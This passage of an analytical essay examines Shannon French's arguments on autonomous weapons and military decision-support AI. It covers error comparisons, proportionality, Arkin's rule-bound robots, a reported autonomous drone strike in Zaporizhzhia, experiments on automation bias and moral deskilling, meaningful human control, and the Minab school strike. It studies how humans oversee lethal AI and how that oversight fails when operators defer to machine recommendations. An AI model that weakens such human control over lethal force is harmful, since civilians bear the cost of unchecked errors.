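French thinks the kind of mistake software makes matters as well as the number. An army might argue that only results count, so it should use the software if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. French finds this way of comparing error rates tempting but possibly "fundamentally misguided". She imagines medical triage software that makes fewer errors than human medics but consistently underestimates the chances of one race or gender, and she thinks using it would be unethical. For weapons, she asks whether mistaking a child's toy for a gun is worse than mistaking a carton of cigarettes for a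 bomb.

She also describes a summer camp that used face recognition to help parents find photos of their children. Of the six pictures the software picked out for her, four showed her daughter, one showed a child who looked nothing like her, and one showed only trees and other objects. French herself found 61 pictures of her daughter. She calls this an unscientific case study, but it illustrates why machine errors may be hard to guard against, since no parent would mistake trees for their child or think to check for that error.

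These are good reasons to compare errors more carefully, but not to stop comparing them. An army could count the deaths of children separately and check whether mistakes fall mainly on one ethnic group. If a machine did better on every measure that mattered, the strangeness of its remaining mistakes would be a weak reason to accept more deaths from human error.

### Is proportionality beyond a machine?

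Proportionality, the rule against excessive harm to civilians, can be hard to apply even when the attacker knows exactly who is in a targeted building. French leaves this argument to Sharkey, who wrote that no sensor or computation would let a robot determine whether an attack is proportionate, and that there is no known metric for "needless, superfluous or disproportionate suffering".

The limits on sensors and computation are technical and may not last. Armed forces already use software to estimate how far a blast will reach and how many people it may harm. The lack of a metric, by contrast, applies to people too, so if it disqualified robots, it would also disqualify commanders.

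Sharkey's conclusion that the rule requires human judgment therefore needs another premise, perhaps that experienced commanders can judge well without a metric and machines cannot. Researchers could test this premise by giving officers and software the same cases and checking whether the software's answers fall within the range the officers consider reasonable, and a future system might pass.

French may instead mean that weighing civilian lives against military gain is a value judgment that only a person may make, because someone has to be responsible for it. No test could refute this claim and no advance in AI would weaken it. This reading also fits French best. But the argument then depends on her views about responsibility, and the lack of a metric adds little to it.

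Supporters of autonomous weapons have not solved the problem. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* calls for detailed specifications for proportionality but does not provide any. With a fixed limit on civilian deaths, as in Miller's example from Gaza, a person still makes the value judgment, but earlier and without seeing the target.

### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin thinks the comparison with people favors machines. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he asks only that machines behave better than human soldiers, not perfectly. He relies heavily on a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. More than a third thought torture acceptable if it saved a comrade's life. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice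 as likely to report mistreating noncombatants.

Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even after training, to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, because rage and fear overwhelm them. A robot does not feel rage or fear, get tired, or grieve for a friend. It also has no need to save itself, so when it cannot tell whether a figure is armed, it can wait and risk being destroyed. A soldier in the same position may have to shoot first to survive.

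In his design, programmers give the robot the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the coordinates of protected places such as hospitals and schools. The robot can fire only if the attack meets every requirement, and it holds fire if this is uncertain. A human can override it, but first gets a reminder that the attack may be a war crime.

According to *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, a drone of this kind would not have bombed the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. That is plausible if someone had loaded the hospital's coordinates. But the US military's investigation found that the crew that bombed the hospital had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and a drone launched in the same way would have lacked it too.

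Critics also object that no set of rules can cover every situation on a battlefield. Arkin's defender accepts this and wants to add systems that learn moral habits as children do. Arkin opposes this because such a robot could not justify its choices and its operators could not reliably predict them. The defender replies that people are unpredictable too, and that they often invent their justifications afterward. Still, a robot that learned its morals from examples might rely on irrelevant features of those examples, as the wolf classifier did.

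French replies that Arkin compares imperfect people with theoretical robots, which makes his claim difficult to test. She also does not accept that soldiers are bound to commit crimes under stress. She writes that crimes are the exception, at least in regular, well-disciplined units, and that research into their causes can improve training.

The first reply was fair in 2022, but it becomes weaker as armies build autonomous weapons that they could test. The second needs figures, and French gives none. The Iraq survey partly supports each side. One in ten troops reported hitting people or damaging property, which is too many to dismiss, but most reported neither, and the figure does not cover killings.

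A better reply would start from her point that tragic mistakes are more common than deliberate crimes. Lacking anger does not help a machine that has mistaken a camera for a rifle, but lacking fear might, because the machine can wait for a better look. Arkin's best argument is therefore that a robot can be patient. This works when only the robot is in danger, and much less well when it has to protect soldiers or civilians nearby.

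### Two officers

Patience also matters in French's story of Colonel Michael Campbell, who held fire on three tanks in Somalia and then saw children climb out. French offers it as an example of human restraint under great risk. The tanks were real, so even a missile that could tell tanks from cars perfectly would have destroyed them with the children inside. A robot built to Arkin's design might have waited, as Campbell did. But Campbell had infantry around him, and the robot's programmers might well have programmed it to treat a turret turning toward the infantry as an attack.

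One anecdote shows that such restraint is possible, not that it is usual, and Ramos also describes a case with the opposite outcome. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorized them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

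Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He still wants people to make such decisions, though he thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. French would probably accept that use of AI. But neither man's story shows how often people or machines get such decisions wrong.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

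The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was much simpler than the machine Arkin imagines. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think it was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six drones, none of which sent radio signals. The drones had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The experts found stored images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of targets it could recognize. They believe an operator chooses the place to attack and the drone picks its final target there by itself.

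The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said in September that the reports horrified him and joined calls for an urgent ban on such weapons, according to Global Issues' *AI* (2026). Reuters had not verified the reports, according to its story in Citizen Digital, *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. Ukraine is testing similar systems in Crimea, with no reported deaths so far.

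The drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering shrapnel, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). If the Ukrainian account is right, the software did not mistake civilians for soldiers, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it checked for people. Someone had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and after launch nobody could call off the attack to spare civilians there.

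This supports French's view that recognizing an object differs from judging whether to attack it. It does not show that a more capable machine would fail, since there is no sign that the developers tried to build Arkin's cautious robot. But it is also a problem for Arkin if developers don't build such robots, and his defender concedes that other armies could design theirs to fire when in doubt.

Drones with human operators also killed civilians that month. Meduza's *437 civilians dead, 2,610 hurt* (2026) reports that the UN counted at least 437 civilians killed in Ukraine in July 2026, including 111 killed by short-range drones near the front. Danielle Bell, who heads the UN human rights mission there, explains in UNOG Newsroom's *UN Human Rights spokesperson Thameen Al Kheetan and Danielle Bell* that the operators of these drones can see their targets in real time. The figures don't show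 whether autonomous drones are more dangerous than piloted ones, because they don't include the number of flights. Some of the 111 deaths may have been mistakes, but if an operator recognized a civilian on the screen and attacked anyway, better target recognition would not have prevented the death.

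## Is a human in the loop enough?

French ends *War and Technology* by asking armed forces to keep the human in the loop. In a chapter they wrote together, she and Lisa Lindsay are less sure that this protects anyone. They warn that a person who is only "somewhere in the loop", with the job of checking the machine, may accept whatever it recommends. A human then approves the strike, but the machine's recommendation has in effect determined it. Keeping a human in the loop therefore achieves little unless people can still judge for themselves when they use such software. Psychologists have studied whether they can since at least the early 1990s, mostly in aviation.

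### Pilots and students

French and Lindsay rely most on a flight-simulator study by the psychologist Linda Skitka. People with an automated aid noticed 59 percent of the problems that the aid failed to announce, while people without one noticed 97 percent of the same problems.

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* confirms these figures. Eighty undergraduates followed a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the instruments never were. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although their instruments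 contradicted the aid.

French and Lindsay leave out that the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid helped more on the 88 events where it worked than it hurt on the 12 where it failed. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, these averages imply that it would have lowered their scores once it failed on about one event in five. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equal, and a commander cannot make up for bombing a school by correctly identifying a dozen trucks.

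The study also casts doubt on French and Lindsay's explanation that people trust computers too much. The students followed the aid even though they thought it was only about 82 percent reliable, when it was really 94 percent reliable. Perhaps they had stopped looking at the gauges. If so, telling soldiers that their software makes mistakes will not be enough, because the experimenters had told the students the same thing about the aid.

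A smaller study, Mosier, Palmer and Degani's *Electronic Checklists* (1992), supports the same conclusion. Flight crews in a simulator had to deal with engine trouble. According to French and Lindsay, an automated checklist suggested shutting down one engine when the ordinary instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three quarters of the crews with this checklist shut down the less damaged engine, compared with one quarter of those with a paper list. French and Lindsay take these proportions from a later article by Skitka, and there were too few crews for the exact numbers to mean much. The cockpit recordings, which are more informative, show that crews with the automated checklist discussed much less information before they acted, which again suggests that they stopped looking for more.

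### Experiments with soldiers

Neither study involved anyone deciding whom to kill. Three more recent experiments with soldiers and officer cadets found much less automation bias.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 West Point cadets a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets then received advice, some of it wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries.

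The researchers think that military education and AI training may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. Michael Horowitz, one of the three, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The order of events may also matter, because the cadets had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, unlike Skitka's students or an officer who starts work with a list of targets from a computer. The experiment also did not test whether cadets would miss something that the AI failed to mention, which is the error behind French and Lindsay's 59 percent.

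For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software rather than from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study.

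The comparison shows which source people prefer, but not whether they check either one properly. Someone could approve most of the software's targets without much thought and still approve more of a colleague's. The paper discusses reports that many operators of Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's output reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the fault lay in the rules, and a more vigilant operator could not have corrected it.

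The third experiment is the most awkward for French and Lindsay. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The stranger might carry a rifle or a camera, for example, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had AI-style labels on the objects, and some labels were wrong. The labels, right or wrong, made no detectable difference to the decisions, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes.

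People do not always defer to machines, so French and Lindsay's claim that humans are "far too trusting" of computers is too sweeping. Soldiers seem to resist bad advice when they can see the evidence for themselves or have already formed a view. But none of these experiments had people work for months with a system that is almost always right. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate. French's doubts about what AI can recognize have held up poorly, but progress in AI makes this worry more serious, because the overseers of a system that makes fewer mistakes are less likely to catch the ones that remain.

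### Overseers out of practice

French and Lindsay expect oversight to get worse over time because of moral deskilling, Shannon Vallor's term for losing ethical judgment through lack of practice. Dobos and colleagues describe the skill as noticing what matters morally in a situation, weighing it, reaching a judgment and acting on it. A soldier who is out of practice may fail to see that a malfunctioning system is drifting toward unlawful targets, or may feel too unsure to object. Soldiers also cannot learn the skill by watching the machine, because how it selects targets is usually hidden.

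French and Lindsay compare this with navigation by the stars. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring it when satellite navigation arrived. The academy later restored the requirement, after the fleet reported that the skill was a useful backup and helped sailors notice when their GPS was malfunctioning.

The comparison is helpful but incomplete. A navigator who distrusts the GPS can check it by taking a bearing, but an officer who thinks a strike would kill too many civilians has no instrument to settle the matter. French and Lindsay also cite no measurements of moral deskilling in soldiers, which would probably take years to collect. Most soldiers rarely have to decide whether to kill anyone, with or without AI, so much of their practice has to come from training. An army could copy the Navy by making officers regularly decide difficult cases with the software switched off.

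### The option generator

French and Lindsay's remedy is to change the information the software gives people. Their option generator takes in the mission's aims, the laws of war, the current rules of engagement and data from the surroundings. It can point out facts, challenge assumptions and, if there is time, set out the advantages and disadvantages of several courses of action. It must never offer just one, because a single option becomes "the voice of authority". The soldiers interpret the law themselves and are free to reject an action that is legal but wrong.

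French and Lindsay apply the idea to Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in November 2005 after a bomb killed a fellow Marine. According to Kevin Mullaney and Mitt Regan, the Marines failed to notice that a civilian car was riding too high to be full of weapons and explosives. An AI system might have reported, "Apparent civilian car detected. Not carrying a heavy load." It might also have reminded them that civilians were probably present, that the rules forbade them to fire unless fired upon, and that nobody was firing. French and Lindsay hope that such a reminder would work like the dissenting voice in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people following harmful orders often stopped once somebody else questioned the orders.

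This is an attractive use of AI, but banning single options does little to ensure it. Whoever writes the list can shape the decision by leaving something out. A system that offers a missile, a bomb or artillery gives three options, none of which spares the target. French and Lindsay do not require the list to include waiting or doing nothing. They also accept that the programming must balance tactical aims against wider strategic ones, so some of the value judgments are built into the software before any soldier sees the list. French objected to the application that rated three men 59 percent likely to be hostile, even though it offered three options.

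Time pressure is another difficulty. French and Lindsay want to relieve soldiers who are overwhelmed by information, but someone with five seconds may find four options harder to handle than one, and will probably take the option at the top. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgment may become a matter of procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. The option generator seems better suited to a headquarters planning tomorrow's operations than to a patrol under fire, for which the short reminder is more promising than a list.

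But the reminder does not fit French's other rules. "Likely civilians" is the kind of label French rejects in her own chapter. The reminder also applies the rules of engagement to the facts, which the soldiers were supposed to do themselves, and it clearly favors holding fire.

French would rather err on the side of treating people as noncombatants, so she finds a mistaken "civilian" label more acceptable than a mistaken "hostile" one, since a soldier who has held fire can usually still shoot later. This preference does not solve the problem of authority. If a system usually warns of civilians, soldiers may take the absence of a warning as permission to fire. Skitka's students made this kind of mistake when they overlooked events that their aid had not announced. The Australian experiment suggests the opposite danger, that soldiers would ignore correct warnings. French's preference settles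 which kind of error the software should favor, but an army would still have to test whether soldiers look for civilians themselves when no warning appears.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners have tried to solve the same problem with the idea of "meaningful human control," which Article 36, a British organization that works on the harm caused by weapons, introduced into the debate in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a button because a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. It later asked for predictable technology, accurate information for the user, time to judge and intervene, and clear accountability. Neither of French's chapters uses the phrase, but French and Lindsay make the same point when they warn about being "somewhere in the loop."

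The US standard is looser. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander might meet the standard by choosing where, when and against what kind of target an autonomous weapon may operate. Some supporters of meaningful human control would accept that, at least for weapons that shoot down incoming missiles, but French's closing demand for a human in the loop appears to exclude it.

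No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. States asked a group of experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. In its May 2025 draft, which Kahn and colleagues quote, the group told states to take measures against automation bias. By October 2024, nearly 60 states had also endorsed a political declaration that calls for training to reduce this bias.

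French adds to these standards by looking closely at what appears on the soldier's screen, while much of the diplomatic debate concerns whether a person can authorize or stop a weapon. She also asks how years of deferring to a machine affect the person using it. Both concerns apply to decision-support systems, which the UN talks on autonomous weapons largely leave aside.

However, her demands are vague about details an army would need. She does not specify how many targets one officer may approve in an hour, what evidence the officer must see, or what happens to an officer who often refuses. Without such rules, a commander could satisfy her wording by having one tired lieutenant approve a strike every minute.

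Shereshevsky warns that AI targeting may enormously increase destruction even if officers examine each new target properly and every strike is lawful. Human analysts might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might find fifty in a day, and officers might approve most of them. The law permits attacks on such targets but does not require them, and in the past armies held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest setting stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes that rely on such software, or allowing those strikes only against high-value targets. French's option generator has no comparable limit on overall destruction.

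### Minab and the Anthropic dispute

The strike on the girls' school in Minab shows why these details matter. The strike killed many children, but its causes are still disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting software, says there is no evidence that its product was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

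If outdated intelligence was the main cause, a note that nobody had checked the site recently might have saved the children. French favors plain information of this kind. Several options for attacking the same building would not have helped. If officers ignored warnings, the software may have mattered less than the pressure to keep up the pace. Overreliance on AI would be the best evidence for French and Lindsay, but it remains an allegation, and nobody has shown publicly what the people who approved the strike saw or how long they had to decide.

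The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned the opposite case, in which no human approves the attack. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so limiting the models to lawful purposes would not have ruled out their use in such weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that these weapons might one day be needed for defense. French would support the refusal, but she would still object if the models became reliable, because she does not think a machine can be responsible for a killing.

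Anthropic's limits also did not cover software that helps people choose targets. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the Minab strike. Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). This would not reassure French and Lindsay, because a human also made the final decision in most of the cases that worried them, including the Vincennes.
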